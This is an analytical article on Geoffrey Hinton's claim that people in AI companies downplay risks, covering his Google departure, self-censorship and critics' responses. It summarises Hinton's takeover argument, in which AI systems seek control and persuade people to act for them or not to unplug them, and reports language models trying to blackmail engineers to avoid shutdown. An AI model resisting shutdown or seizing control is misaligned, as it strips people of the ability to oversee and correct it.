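# Geoffrey Hinton's claims that AI researchers hide their concern about AI risk

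## Why did Hinton leave Google, and what could he not say there?

Geoffrey Hinton (born 1947) is a British-Canadian computer scientist and one of the founders of modern neural-network research. Neural networks are programs that learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units, and nearly all of today's AI is built from them. Hinton began working on them in 1972 as a graduate student in Edinburgh, when most of his colleagues thought the idea was a waste of time. In the 1980s he helped show that a network could learn useful representations of words through backpropagation, a procedure that sends the network's error backwards through its layers to work out how each connection should change. In 2012 two of his students, Ilya Sutskever and Alex Krizhevsky, built the image-recognition network AlexNet with his help, and much of the field switched to neural networks soon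 afterwards. Google bought the three men's small company for $44 million, and Hinton worked there half time from 2013 to 2023, as he told the University of Edinburgh (2024) in an oral-history interview. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, the best-known prize in computing, with Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, and the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics with John Hopfield.

Since leaving Google in spring 2023, Hinton has given many interviews about the dangers of AI. In some of them he has said that he censored himself at Google, and that many people in large companies play down the risks in public. He is the best source on whether he censored himself, though he has not always given the same main reason for leaving.

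Hinton divides the risk of serious harm from AI into two parts. The first is misuse by people. In an interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*, transcribed by The Singju Post (2025), he gave cyberattacks, engineered viruses and corrupted elections as examples. He said misuse makes up most of the risks and all of the short-term ones. The second is takeover risk, the chance that systems more intelligent than people gain control and may kill or displace them. He also calls this the existential threat, and he talks about it more than misuse because many people doubt it is real.

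Hinton's argument for takeover risk starts with people letting AI systems set their own sub-goals, which they will do because a system that can break a task into steps gets more done. More control helps with almost any goal, so a capable system is likely to adopt control as a sub-goal even if nobody intended it. A system much more intelligent than people may not need to operate any machinery itself, since it can persuade people to do so.

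Hinton often puts the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at 10 to 20%, but he told Steven Bartlett, the host of *The Diary of a CEO*, that the figure is "just gut". He placed it between two positions he thinks are extreme, those of LeCun, who expects people to stay in charge of what they build, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer who is confident that superintelligent AI would kill everyone. Two years earlier, when pressed for a number in *The godfather of AI*, a *Spectator* interview (Lazarus, 2023), Hinton first declined, then loosely followed Pascal in saying that with two alternatives and very little understanding of what is going on, "you should say 50 per cent". Neither number comes from a calculation, so the difference between them is poor evidence that he became less worried.

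### The resignation

Hinton's departure from Google became public on 1 May 2023, in an interview with Cade Metz of the *New York Times*. Metz reported that Hinton had quit so he could speak freely about the risks of AI, and that part of him regretted his life's work. Hinton objected on Twitter the same day that Metz had implied he left to criticise Google. He wrote that he had left so he could talk about the dangers of AI "without considering how this impacts ...", and added that the company had acted very responsibly.

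Two days later he spoke by video link at EmTech Digital, a conference run by *MIT Technology Review*. According to the machine transcript in Coconote's *Hinton's Insights on AI's Future*, he gave two reasons for leaving. He was 75 and forgot things when he programmed, so it was time to retire, and he had recently changed his mind about how digital intelligence compares with the brain. Towards the end he said that a professor he admired had also influenced him by telling him he needed to speak out because people would listen to him. He also complained that Metz had tried very hard to get him to express regret, and that the *Times* had printed his eventual "maybe slight regrets" as regrets. Lazarus, who saw him on the day the story broke, quotes him as saying "I don't really have regrets".

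That complaint matters for another of Metz's paraphrases. Metz wrote that Hinton had signed neither of two open letters that spring, and that he had not wanted to criticise Google or other companies publicly until he had quit. According to Brown's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI*, one letter called for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems and had drawn more than 27,000 signatures. The other, from leaders of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, called for collaboration on the technology's promise and risks.

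Metz's account of why Hinton did not sign the letters is probably accurate but omits a second reason. Hinton publicly corrected him on Google and on regret but seems to have let this point stand, and it agrees with what he has said since about working for a company. But at EmTech, when he no longer had an employer to protect, Hinton said that halting development might be rational but that nobody could make it happen. He argued that China would carry on if the United States stopped and that governments want the weapons, so "it's silly to sign petitions saying please stop now". He might well have refused to sign the pause letter even in retirement. This objection does not apply to the other letter, which called for collaboration. The only reason he is known to have given for not signing that one is that he did not want to criticise companies.

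In July 2025, on the One Decision podcast episode *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), Kate McCann asked Hinton what he had been unable to say at Google. He replied that the media love the story of an honest scientist who could speak out only by resigning. "It's a great story and it's a myth," he said. He said he left because he was 75 and could no longer program effectively, and that his wish to talk about risks at a particular meeting affected only the precise timing. He had told Bartlett a month earlier that this meeting was the *MIT Technology Review* conference.

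Journalists had told the story that way. Fortune (2023) reported that he had resigned "specifically to share his concerns", and the headline of CBS News' *"Godfather of artificial intelligence" leaves Google* (2023) gave the same motive. Hinton himself, in a tweet written to correct the *Times*, gave the freedom to talk about AI as his reason for leaving and did not mention his age.

Hinton gave retirement as a reason from the start. When Lazarus met him at his house in London, ten minutes after the *Times* announcement, Hinton called his reasons "complicated". The first was that at 75 he found technical work harder and harder. He also wanted to stop censoring himself and to tell the public how responsible Google had been, which would be more credible from outside the company. He put age first in the longer explanations he gave that week, both to Lazarus and at EmTech.

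In May 2024, Hinton said that he had decided to retire at 75 anyway and had not left only to talk about the dangers of AI (Digital Watch, *Keynote interview with Geoffrey Hinton (remote) and Nicholas Thompson (in-person)*, 2024). He then said that around March 2023 he had talked to other people who were scared of the existential threat, including the Toronto computer scientist Roger Grosse. They encouraged him to go public, and he decided to leave Google, in his words, "so that I could speak freely". Taken alone, that explanation is close to the story he called a myth a year later.

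The accounts are compatible, because he was going to retire at about that age anyway and his alarm about AI settled the date. But the weight he gave each reason changed. In 2023 he gave the wish to speak freely as one of several reasons and did not rank them; by 2025 he said it explained only the timing. People's memories of their own motives shift over two years, so the interviews from the week he left are probably more reliable on the ranking, and they leave it open. He has consistently contradicted the popular claim that Google stopped him from speaking freely.

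### Self-censorship without an order

Hinton says that Google wanted him to stay. On One Decision, he recalled his boss suggesting that he stay and do safety research, and promising "we'll let you say what you like". He told Bartlett about a slightly narrower offer, in which Google encouraged him to stay and do whatever he liked on AI safety. Hinton is the only source for both versions. *'The Godfather of A.I.' just quit Google* (Prakash, 2023) quotes a farewell statement by Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, that does not mention an offer. Still, Hinton has little to gain from inventing one, since it makes his resignation look less heroic.

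He turned the offer down because he thinks an employee who has permission to speak is still not free to. Permission takes away the fear of punishment, but the employee still draws a salary and feels loyal to the company. In his account, someone who takes a company's money can't keep its interests out of his mind, so before he says anything in public about a danger, he considers how the remark will affect the company. If it will do damage, making it feels disloyal, even when he could get away with it. ("It just feels wrong to me," Hinton told Bartlett.) So he softens the remark or drops it without being ordered to, which is self-censorship in the strict sense.

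This part of Hinton's account has hardly changed. On the day the *Times* story appeared, he told Lazarus that there is "inevitable self-censorship if you work for an organisation", even if Google gives no instructions about what to say.

When Hinton says that nobody can take a company's money without being influenced by its interests, he could mean either of two effects. Loyalty can stop an employee from stating a view he holds. A salary can also change the view itself, so that he honestly comes to think the risk is small and has nothing to hide. The second effect cannot have been very strong in Hinton's own case, because he became frightened of AI while Google was still paying him.

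Hinton's praise of Google was also less credible while he worked there, so he told Lazarus that he could defend the company better from outside. He did so right away at EmTech, saying that Google had developed the transformer, the network design behind today's chatbots, and had then held such systems back for several years, partly to protect its reputation. He did not think Google had done anything wrong, arguing that it had little choice but to compete once OpenAI had built similar systems and Microsoft had released them.

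So Hinton was not holding back an accusation against Google, or if he was, he still has not made it. He does not name a fact, an incident or a risk estimate in any of these interviews that he kept to himself while working there. He told Bartlett that he had wanted to talk freely about "AI safety", but when asked, he said he could have done that at Google. He describes a general discomfort about warning the public against a technology that his employer was selling.

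Hinton still had financial and personal ties to the AI industry after he left Google. At EmTech, a reporter from the *Globe and Mail* asked whether he would keep his investment in Cohere, a company that builds large language models. He said he would, partly because the people there were his friends. In 2025 he described himself as "responsible to nobody", which is true in the sense that he answers to no employer. But by his own reasoning, shares and friendships can be expected to have some influence on what a person says.

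### Before and after

Readers can try to check his account by comparing what he said as an employee with what he said afterwards. CBS published an interview with him on 25 March 2023, five weeks before the *Times* story, and *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* transcribes part of it. Hinton said that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 or less and would not completely rule out five. The interviewer, Brook Silva-Braga, asked whether he shared the concern that such systems could be massively dangerous. "I do a bit," he said, and turned to political systems and to Vladimir Putin, who he thought would use autonomous weapons right away. Asked for the chance of AI wiping out humanity, he laughed and put it somewhere between nought and 100 per cent. He then said, "I think it's not inconceivable. That's all I'll say."

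The transcriber concluded at the time that Hinton seemed more worried about misuse than about AI escaping control, and that he might have a higher estimate he did not want to state on the record.

At EmTech on 3 May, Hinton emphasised the existential threat instead, calling it "serious and fairly close", and said that he was sounding the alarm. He thought it quite conceivable that humanity is "just a passing phase in the evolution of intelligence", and that machines might keep people for a while to run the power stations. When someone asked about jobs, he answered at some length, but said that he was no expert and that his alarm concerned AI taking control. In October he told Scott Pelley of CBS's *60 Minutes* that humanity does not know what it is doing. Pelley (2023), in *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks*, introduced him as a man who saw a chance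 that the machines could take over. Hogg (2023), in *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'*, reported from the same interview that Hinton expected humans to become the second most intelligent beings on the planet. According to CBS News, he was not sure that any path forward guarantees safety.

This is the pattern we would expect if Google had been restraining him, and "That's all I'll say" sounds as if he was holding something back, but his opinions were also changing during the same months. He told Thompson that he became acutely aware of the existential threat at the beginning of 2023, while trying to work out how analog hardware could run large language models on about 30 watts, roughly the power of a brain. The work convinced him that digital systems have an advantage that brains can never have. Many identical copies of a digital model can each train on different data and then pool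 what they have learned by averaging their connection strengths, which transfers trillions of bits, whereas a person conveys perhaps 100 bits in a spoken sentence.

Other developments influenced him in the same way. Google's language model PaLM could explain why a joke was funny, which he had long treated as a landmark, and ChatGPT had come out a few months before. At EmTech he described a puzzle he had given GPT-4, which OpenAI had released only that March. In the puzzle, some rooms in his house were blue, yellow paint faded to white within a year, and he wanted all the rooms to be white within two years. GPT-4 told him to paint the blue rooms yellow. He said in that talk that he had changed his mind completely "over the last few months", so his caution on CBS may have accurately reflected an opinion that was still forming.

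His own dates also partly support the opposite reading. If he was acutely aware of the threat at the start of the year, then "a bit" in late March understated what he believed. But he gave that date more than a year afterwards, and he told Bartlett that the realisation took "a eureka month or two", so his dates are too loose to establish what he thought in a particular week of March.

The interviewers also asked different questions. Silva-Braga had invited Hinton to laugh off the question about extinction, whereas the people who questioned him in May wanted to know why he had just resigned. He was still reluctant to give a number after he resigned, and his first answer to Lazarus on 1 May was again "I don't want to give a number". To isolate Google's effect, we would need to know what he was saying in private in March 2023, for instance to Grosse and the others who were urging him to go public.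 If he was telling them that the threat was serious and close while telling CBS that it worried him a bit, that would be self-censorship of the kind he describes. Without that comparison, the main evidence that he censored himself is his own account.

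## What has Hinton said about other researchers and the companies?

Hinton knows his own reasons for keeping quiet, but he has to infer what other people think and do not say. In 2023 he said that anyone who works for an organisation inevitably self-censors. He applied this idea to the AI industry most plainly in July 2025, when he said that many people in big companies were downplaying the risks in public. In most of his other remarks about companies, he instead accuses them of putting profit ahead of safety. A company can do that while describing the danger honestly, so those remarks are weak evidence of hidden concern.

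### The Nobel remarks of 2024

Soon after learning of his Nobel Prize on 8 October 2024, Hinton spoke by phone with the prize's website, which published the conversation in the Nobel Prize's *Geoffrey Hinton* (2024). He said that governments could force big companies to spend much more on safety research, so that companies like OpenAI "can't just put safety research on the back burner". He gave no details on the call, but in June 2025 he told Bartlett he was fairly sure that OpenAI had indicated it would devote a significant fraction of its computing power to safety research and had then reduced that fraction, though he did not know the precise details. Bartlett replied that the press had reported it, so this ground for the complaint was public knowledge.

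Later on 8 October, at a press conference held by the University of Toronto, Hinton thanked his mentors and students and said he was particularly proud that one of the students had "fired Sam Altman", the chief executive of OpenAI. He meant Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist when he and three other board members dismissed Altman in November 2023. Sutskever soon regretted it, and Altman was back within days (Hetzner, 2024, *New Nobel Prize winner, AI godfather Geoffrey Hinton, says he's proud*). When someone asked Hinton to explain, he said it had turned out over time that Altman was "much less concerned with safety than with profits".

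He also said that "quite a few good researchers" believe AI will become more intelligent than people within 20 years, and that everyone needs to think hard about what happens then. He did not suggest that they were hiding this belief. Hetzner's report, BetaKit's *'AI godfather' Geoffrey Hinton co-wins 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics* and the University of Toronto's selection of his answers, *In his words*, include no remark about colleagues who worry more than they say.

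The reports of the laureates' press conference in Stockholm on 7 December contain none either. In the Canadian Press account, CKPG Today's *Nobel recipient Geoffrey Hinton wishes he thoughts of AI safety sooner* (2024), he criticises governments, saying they would not regulate their own use of autonomous weapons. The Agence France-Presse account, GMA News' *Nobel laureates urge strong AI regulation*, gives much of its space to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind and a chemistry laureate that year. All these accounts are selective, so Hinton may have said something about silent colleagues that nobody printed, but a reporter who heard it would probably have used it because it would have made a good story.

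In an interview recorded on 6 December, the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), Hinton said researchers differ on when AI will surpass human intelligence, but that among the leading ones "there's very little disagreement" that it will. This is a claim about capability, not about hidden concern, since a researcher can accept it and still expect things to go well. In the same answer, Hinton mentioned people who think we will always be able to control such systems because we will build them that way. He thought they were wrong, but he did not accuse them of pretending.

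He also gave a reason why a researcher might say nothing about takeover risk without hiding any worry. He said most people don't think about the problem until it gets close, and that he wished he had thought about it sooner himself.

His banquet speech on 10 December was harsher. BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton decries tech companies chasing "short-term profits"* prints the full text, in which he told the guests that "we now have evidence" that if profit-driven companies create beings more intelligent than people, "our safety will not be the top priority". He did not say what the evidence was, though his remarks in October suggest that he had OpenAI in mind. In a CBS News interview the next year, he criticised OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta and Google for putting too much weight on short-term profits and too little on safety, according to the summary in TechRadar's *The Godfather of AI is more worried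 than ever*. He had praised Google in May 2023.

### Altman, Sutskever and an unnamed executive

Hinton first linked an AI executive's public statements to profit, or at least did so most explicitly, in his June 2025 interview on *The Diary of a CEO*. Bartlett asked whether Altman had a good moral compass. "We'll see," Hinton said, adding that he did not know Altman and did not want to comment. When Bartlett pressed him, Hinton said that in an interview some years earlier Altman had more or less cheerfully declared that AI would probably kill us all, though he conceded that these were not Altman's exact words. Now, Hinton said, Altman was telling people not to worry too much. He suspected that the change was "driven by seeking after money", and when Bartlett suggested power, he said it was some combination of the two.

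This comparison of Altman's statements at two different times is the closest Hinton comes to showing that a particular person downplays the risk. But downplaying a risk means describing it as smaller than one believes it is, and the comparison doesn't show what Altman believes now. He may have become less worried, just as Hinton became much more worried within a few months. Altman's financial interest is a good reason to discount his reassurances, but he would have that interest whether or not he believed them.

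Bartlett then said that a billionaire friend, who knows many of the people building the biggest AI companies, had warned him over lunch in London that they say different things in private than in public. The friend claimed to know the head of one of these companies very well. According to the friend, this man privately expects a kind of dystopia in which nobody works and everyone has huge amounts of free time, and he does not much care about the harm. Bartlett had watched the man's interviews and concluded that he was lying to the public.

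People who cite the interview as evidence of hidden concern should be careful with this passage, because the story did not come from Hinton. Bartlett, the podcast host, heard it from a friend, who had heard it from an unnamed executive. The executive's private view was also about work and leisure, and Bartlett's version does not mention takeover risk. Hinton asked what these people think is going to happen, then said he was trying to figure out which of three people the executive was. He did not offer a similar story from his own experience, although the conversation gave him an obvious opportunity.

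Hinton said he had no inside information about OpenAI. He and Sutskever have lunch when Sutskever visits his parents in Toronto, but "he doesn't talk to me about what went on at OpenAI". Hinton knows Sutskever well and considers him genuinely concerned about safety, so he thinks that is why Sutskever left. The inference is reasonable and may well be right, but it isn't evidence of how many of Sutskever's former colleagues shared his concern and kept it to themselves.

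### The claim about downplaying

Hinton made his central statement near the end of the One Decision interview, published on 24 July 2025. McCann had asked him several things at once, including what the companies "are not telling us" and what they know that the public does not. He replied that "a lot of the people in big companies, not all of them" have a good grasp of the dangers. He gave "people like Demis Hassabis" as an example, saying that Hassabis really does understand the risks and wants to do something about them. He then said, "Many of the people in big companies I think are downplaying the risks publicly." He moved straight on to the myth of his resignation, and neither host asked who was downplaying the risks or how he knew.

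Hinton made the accusation in one sentence and presented it as his opinion. "People in big companies" could mean chief executives, researchers or press officers. He named nobody who downplays the risks and quoted no misleading statement. He also did not specify which risks he meant, and the conversation had already covered unemployment, weapons, elections and AI takeover. He did not answer the question of what the companies know that the public does not.

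Several outlets reported that Hinton had made Hassabis the sole exception to his criticism. In the transcript, Hinton gives Hassabis as an example of someone who understands the risks, and the words "people like" and "for example" imply that there are others. The mistake is understandable because Hinton praised Hassabis just before criticising "many" people, which could easily sound like a contrast. But he did not say whether Hassabis speaks frankly in public, or claim that nobody else does.

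The error matters because people can hide their concern only if they understand the danger, and Hinton said this understanding is fairly common in the companies. A reader who learns only that Hassabis is the exception could easily conclude that the rest are complacent and have no concern to hide.

Earlier in the interview Hinton gave two better examples of how an organisation's interests can shape what it says. He said that start-ups and big technology companies all claim to favour regulation so long as it does not interfere with innovation, "which basically means we don't like regulation". He also recalled that about ten years before, he and others had written to the British defence ministry asking it to regulate weapons that choose their own targets. By his account, the official who replied spent the first page and a half explaining that there was nothing to worry about and that action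 would be premature, and the second half explaining that such weapons could be very useful, so perhaps the government would not want to regulate them. The official was playing down a risk that his department had a reason to accept, but he worked for a government and was writing about weapons.

### The argument in three premises

Hinton has not set out a formal argument about his colleagues, but his remarks fit together as one:

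1. Many people in the companies see the risk.
2. In public they say less about it than they believe.
3. They hold back because of their employer's interests.

The insiders Hinton has named as seeing the risk are Hassabis and Sutskever, but neither is a good example of someone who hides it. Hassabis told reporters in Stockholm, with Hinton among the laureates present, that AI is "a very important technology to regulate". Sutskever helped remove OpenAI's chief executive, and after leaving the company he founded Safe Superintelligence, which he now runs, to develop AI safely. Hassabis may fear more than he told the reporters, since a call for regulation is much weaker than a warning about extinction, but Hinton has not said that he does.

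Hinton cannot name a colleague who hides a worry without breaking a confidence, so his examples will tend to be people who have already spoken up. He spent ten years at Google and trained many researchers who went on to senior jobs, so he has probably heard things in private that he would not repeat with a name attached. If so, he has better grounds for his belief than the reasons he gives. But he has not described such conversations even anonymously, so readers cannot check.

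Hinton's evidence that insiders say less than they believe is his own experience of self-censorship and Altman's change of tone. The experience is first-hand, but it comes from one man at one company. His self-censorship about takeover risk was also brief, since that threat began to alarm him only months before he left.

Besides the loyalty he felt at Google, Hinton points to the pressure on companies to make money as a reason people would hold back. He told Bartlett that big companies are "legally required to try and maximize profits", and that they do little safety work because it does not make a profit. The legal point is too strong for OpenAI, the company he criticises most. A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI when it dismissed Altman, and in October 2024, as BetaKit reported, the company was still planning its conversion into a for-profit benefit corporation. But the commercial pressure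 was real, and Altman's quick return suggests that the board could not do much about it.

Researchers may say little about AI risk for reasons other than their employer's interests. They might be unsure of their own estimates, or might not want to frighten people about something they think engineers can fix. A salary may also change what researchers believe, not just what they say. The more often that happens, the fewer of them are hiding concern, which weakens Hinton's claim. Surveys, employment contracts and staff letters are better evidence on these questions than Hinton's interviews.

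### Curiosity and short-term profit

Three weeks after One Decision, Hinton gave Fortune a description of the industry that is hard to reconcile with widespread hidden concern. He said that the owners of AI companies are after short-term profits, while researchers work on whatever problems make them curious. He said researchers do not start from a shared question about where humanity is heading. They have "little goals", such as getting a computer to recognise the things in an image or to generate a convincing video (Rogelberg, 2025, *'Godfather of AI' says tech companies aren't concerned with the AI endgame*, 15 August).

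Fortune republished the story on 21 March 2026 with the same headline and quotations, and a closing note that a version had appeared the previous August (Rogelberg, 2026). Readers could mistake it for a new opinion. Hinton made both claims, "they know and keep quiet" and "they don't think about it", within a month of each other in 2025, so they do not show that his view changed in 2026.

The two remarks can both be true. In the Fortune interview, Hinton was talking about what drives research, and a person can work on a problem in video generation out of curiosity and still worry about where the field is going. His "we" also includes himself, and he did that kind of work for decades without worrying much about the end result because he thought superintelligence was far off. The two remarks may also describe different people. Hassabis and Sutskever, the insiders he names as aware of the risk,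 have both been leaders at a frontier lab, a job that includes thinking about strategy and answering journalists' questions. Most researchers have narrower jobs that don't involve answering questions about extinction.

If that is how the remarks fit together, though, his claim is narrower. "A lot of the people in big companies" would mean mostly senior people, and he would have given no evidence that ordinary researchers are privately alarmed. He may also not have thought about how the two remarks fit together. He was answering different questions in different interviews, and McCann had asked specifically about what companies conceal.

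By the end of 2025 he was distinguishing more between companies. On 28 December, on CNN's *State of the Union* (2025), Jake Tapper asked him whether the chief executives building these systems take the risks seriously at all. According to the transcript in Sozai's *'Godfather of AI' Geoffrey Hinton warns*, he said it depends on the company. He said OpenAI had been very concerned with the risks at first and had "progressively moved away from that", while Meta had always cared more about profit. His description of OpenAI resembles what he had said about Altman in June, but this time he described the company's emphasis and did not say that anyone was hiding a belief.

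He went further in November 2026, when he spoke to Channel 4 News in the week that Anthropic first sold shares to the public. Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, paraphrases him as saying it was good that Anthropic is at least warning of the dangers and talking about safety. He also said Anthropic "worries more about safety than the other companies".

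This is consistent with the One Decision claim, which was only that "many" people downplay the risks. But it shows that commercial interest doesn't always keep a company quiet about them. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had talked about AI-assisted bioweapons and the possible end of humanity, and investors bought the shares anyway.

Kennedy reports, however, that Hinton was not convinced by Anthropic's argument that it should press on in case China gets there first. In 2023 he had pointed to China to explain why a halt would not happen, but not as a reason to build the technology. He told Kennedy that a worried researcher might either go to work for a company like Anthropic, in the hope that it gets there first, or "just try and slow everything down anyway".

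## How did colleagues, companies and critics respond?

Few of the people who responded to Hinton disputed that he had censored himself at Google. Some shared his fear of AI, some thought it exaggerated, and some complained that he had kept quiet while Google punished colleagues who spoke up. Others accused the companies of talking up the danger because it suits them, which is the opposite of what Hinton alleges.

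### Google and the scientists who agreed

When the *Times* story came out, Google's Jeff Dean praised Hinton's "foundational breakthroughs" in a statement to CNN. "We remain committed to a responsible approach to AI," Dean said, adding that Google was learning to understand "emerging risks while also innovating boldly". He did not name a risk or say how freely Google's researchers could discuss one in public. He had little reason to, because Hinton had just praised the company, and Hinton's remark about people in big companies downplaying the risks came two years later.

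Yoshua Bengio said on 3 May 2023 that he was "pretty much aligned" with Hinton's concerns, according to the Associated Press article *Scientists warn of AI dangers but don't agree on solutions*. He called Hinton "kind of a pessimistic person" and himself more optimistic, and worried that simply saying "We're doomed" would not help.

Bengio is a useful comparison because he was the only one of the three Turing Award winners who had not taken a job with a tech giant. He had warned for years about job losses, autonomous weapons and biased data, and he signed the pause letter that Hinton did not. His concerns grew in the same period as Hinton's, even though he was a university professor with no such employer to protect. New systems like ChatGPT therefore probably explain a good part of Hinton's change of tone, and leaving Google explains less of it.

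Gary Marcus, a scientist and author who has long disagreed with Hinton about neural networks, sent him a note of appreciation that Monday. In *AI risks, short-term and long*, Marcus wrote that the two still differed on technical details but agreed that the risk was serious and that independent scientists needed to be part of the discussion. The call for independent scientists fits Hinton's view that a salary affects what people say. Marcus and Bengio both support Hinton on AI risk, but neither said he knew of company researchers who were hiding their concern.

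### The complaint that he was late and selective

The angriest responses in 2023 came from former Google employees who had spoken up while they worked there. In December 2020 Google forced out Timnit Gebru, who co-led its ethical AI team, after a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models. Google gives a different account of what happened, according to Rolling Stone India. Within two weeks of her departure, more than 2,600 Google employees had signed a petition denouncing the dismissal, MIT Technology Review (2020) reported. Google fired Margaret Mitchell, another leader of the team, in 2021. The Daily Dot reported that when Hinton resigned, many people in the field pointed to those who had risked their jobs to raise the alarm.

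Mitchell told the Associated Press she was upset that Hinton had not spoken out during his decade in a position of power at Google, especially after Gebru's removal. She said discrimination, hate language and non-consensual pornography were already hurting people, and called it "a privilege" that he could skip over them to "worry about something farther off".

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the Signal Foundation, called Hinton's interviews an "autumn-years redemption tour" in Fast Company's *Researcher Meredith Whittaker says AI’s biggest risk isn’t ‘consciousness’*. She had organised Google staff against Project Maven, a contract to build machine vision for US military drones. She says Google pushed her out in 2019, while Google says she chose to leave. She said she had not seen Hinton at any rally or heard him object when Google hired a union-busting firm. In her view, people who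 stay silent while an employer punishes their colleagues tacitly endorse the punishment.

Whittaker did not know Hinton well, and he could have supported someone privately without her hearing of it. But he mentioned no such support when Jake Tapper asked him on 2 May 2023 whether he wished he had stood behind the whistleblowers more. According to the transcript from CNN (2023), he answered that theirs were "rather different concerns from mine" and that "it's easier to voice concerns if you leave the company first". He added that their concerns "aren't as existentially serious" as the idea of AI becoming more intelligent than people and taking over.

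Whittaker found that answer "stunning". She said the harms happening now fall hardest on Black people, women, disabled people and precarious workers, and are existential for them. She suspected Hinton meant that such harms were not existential to him, a wealthy man with investments in AI. On leaving first, she told Fast Company, "If personal ease is your metric, then you're not wrong." She thought employees achieved more by staying and collectively refusing to do the work. Hinton did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

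Hinton uses "existential" to mean a threat to humanity's survival, which biased software does not pose. Whittaker applies the word to whether particular people can live safely, and she thinks the takeover scenario is largely made up. If she is right about takeover, Hinton is ranking an imaginary danger above real injuries, but if he is right, even a modest chance of extinction could outweigh those injuries without making them less real. They disagree mostly about how likely takeover is. Whittaker argues that people can still unplug the servers, but that would not persuade Hinton, who expects a much more intelligent system to talk people out of it.

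Hinton has a reasonable defence against the charge that he spoke up too late. He could not have warned about an AI takeover in 2020 because he did not yet believe it was close. In a 2021 speech at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, which CNN quoted, he said that lethal autonomous weapons frightened him far more than robots taking over, "which I think is a very long way off". He was working for Google when he gave that public warning about one danger of AI.

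That defence does not answer the charge that Hinton spoke up selectively. He could have objected when Google forced Gebru out even if he did not share her concerns. His remark that it is easier to speak after leaving may explain his silence, but it also supports much of Whittaker's criticism, because she spoke out while still at Google and faced consequences that he avoided.

The departures of Gebru and Mitchell are also better evidence than Hinton's own story that Google's researchers had something to fear. Hinton was a senior scientist who says that Google treated him well and that he held back out of loyalty. A junior researcher who had watched Google remove both leaders of its ethics team would also have worried about losing their job. But thousands of employees were willing to criticise the company together by signing the petition. The dispute over Gebru's paper was also not about AI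 takeover, so we can learn little from it about how many people privately feared that.

### The objection that there is no worry to hide

Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, thought most researchers did not share Hinton's fear. In October 2023, during an argument on Twitter with the physicist Max Tegmark, he wrote that very few of their academic colleagues believed the doomsday scenarios, and he named Hinton and Bengio among the vocal exceptions. If the same is true inside the companies, most of the silence Hinton describes reflects a lack of concern.

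LeCun was talking about academics, though, and Hinton about people in big companies. Both claims could be true if the people who build the most capable systems are more worried than their university colleagues. Neither man gave figures, and each may have been generalising from the people he talks to. LeCun also worked for one of those companies, so by Hinton's reasoning his salary might have influenced what he said or believed. But that reasoning can't show that LeCun was hiding anything, and he probably believes his position, since he argues it so publicly and persistently.

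Hinton has replied by arguing about the technology. In a July 2025 conversation with Nicholas Thompson, summarised in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025), he disagreed with LeCun's optimism and pointed out that language models had already tried to blackmail engineers to avoid being shut down. Such behaviour is a reason to worry, but it doesn't show that other researchers are worried.

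Aidan Gomez's comments are harder to reconcile with Hinton's claims. Gomez co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer as a 20-year-old intern at Google, and he now runs Cohere, in which Hinton kept his investment. In May 2023 he told the Associated Press that the fearmongering about AI was "detached from the reality" of what the systems could do. He said the idea of models somehow getting access to nuclear weapons and causing an extinction was unproductive and harmed practical policy work.

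Gomez sells language models, so he has the kind of commercial interest that Hinton says leads people to downplay risk. But nothing in his remarks suggests that he privately believes something else, and when a reporter asked Hinton about his Cohere shares that week, Hinton did not accuse Gomez of hiding his views. Gomez also argued against a weaker claim than Hinton's, since the takeover Hinton describes does not require access to a missile.

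Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, attacked Hinton's judgement more directly. When Ezra Klein asked him on a *New York Times* podcast in September 2026 about Hinton's estimate of a 10 to 20% chance of catastrophe, Huang said, "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He also called Hinton's warnings irresponsible and brought up Hinton's old advice to stop training radiologists, which had proved wrong (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*).

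Hinton told the *Guardian* the next month that he had been pointing to a serious risk, not making a specific prediction. If you heard that a bus had a 10% chance of crashing, he said, "you wouldn't get on the bus" (Constantin (2026), in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*). The comparison explains why a 10% risk would be enough to act on, but it assumes a figure that Hinton admits is a guess. Huang's broader claim that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong is false, since Hinton was right early on about the promise of neural networks, and Nvidia has profited enormously from their success.

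Hinton's poor forecast about radiologists has some bearing on his claims about other people, though none on whether he softened his own remarks at Google, which he knows at first hand. Someone who is confident that a danger is real may assume that colleagues who talk calmly about it are hiding something. If Hinton overestimates how obvious the risk is, he will probably also overestimate how many insiders see it and keep quiet.

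### The accusation that companies exaggerate

In October 2023 Andrew Ng, a Stanford computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, told the *Australian Financial Review* that some large technology companies were stirring up fear of extinction because they did not want to compete with open-source AI, which anyone can download and adapt. He thought heavy regulation would benefit these companies. Hinton replied on Twitter that he was a counterexample to what he called a conspiracy theory, because he had left Google to speak freely about the existential threat.

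His answer rebuts a strong version of Ng's theory, in which the fear is only a corporate invention, but does little to rebut a weaker one, in which companies use a fear that some scientists sincerely hold. It also relies on the account of his resignation that he called a myth in 2025. He didn't need that account to make his point, since he kept warning about AI takeover for years when he had no employer who could benefit.

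The best-known version of the charge now comes from David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of President Trump's council of advisers on science and technology. In October 2025 he accused Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, of running a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture means that regulated companies shape the rules to their own advantage. Albergotti (2025) disagreed in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*. After years of weighing what companies say, he judged that Clark and Dario Amodei were not faking their concern.

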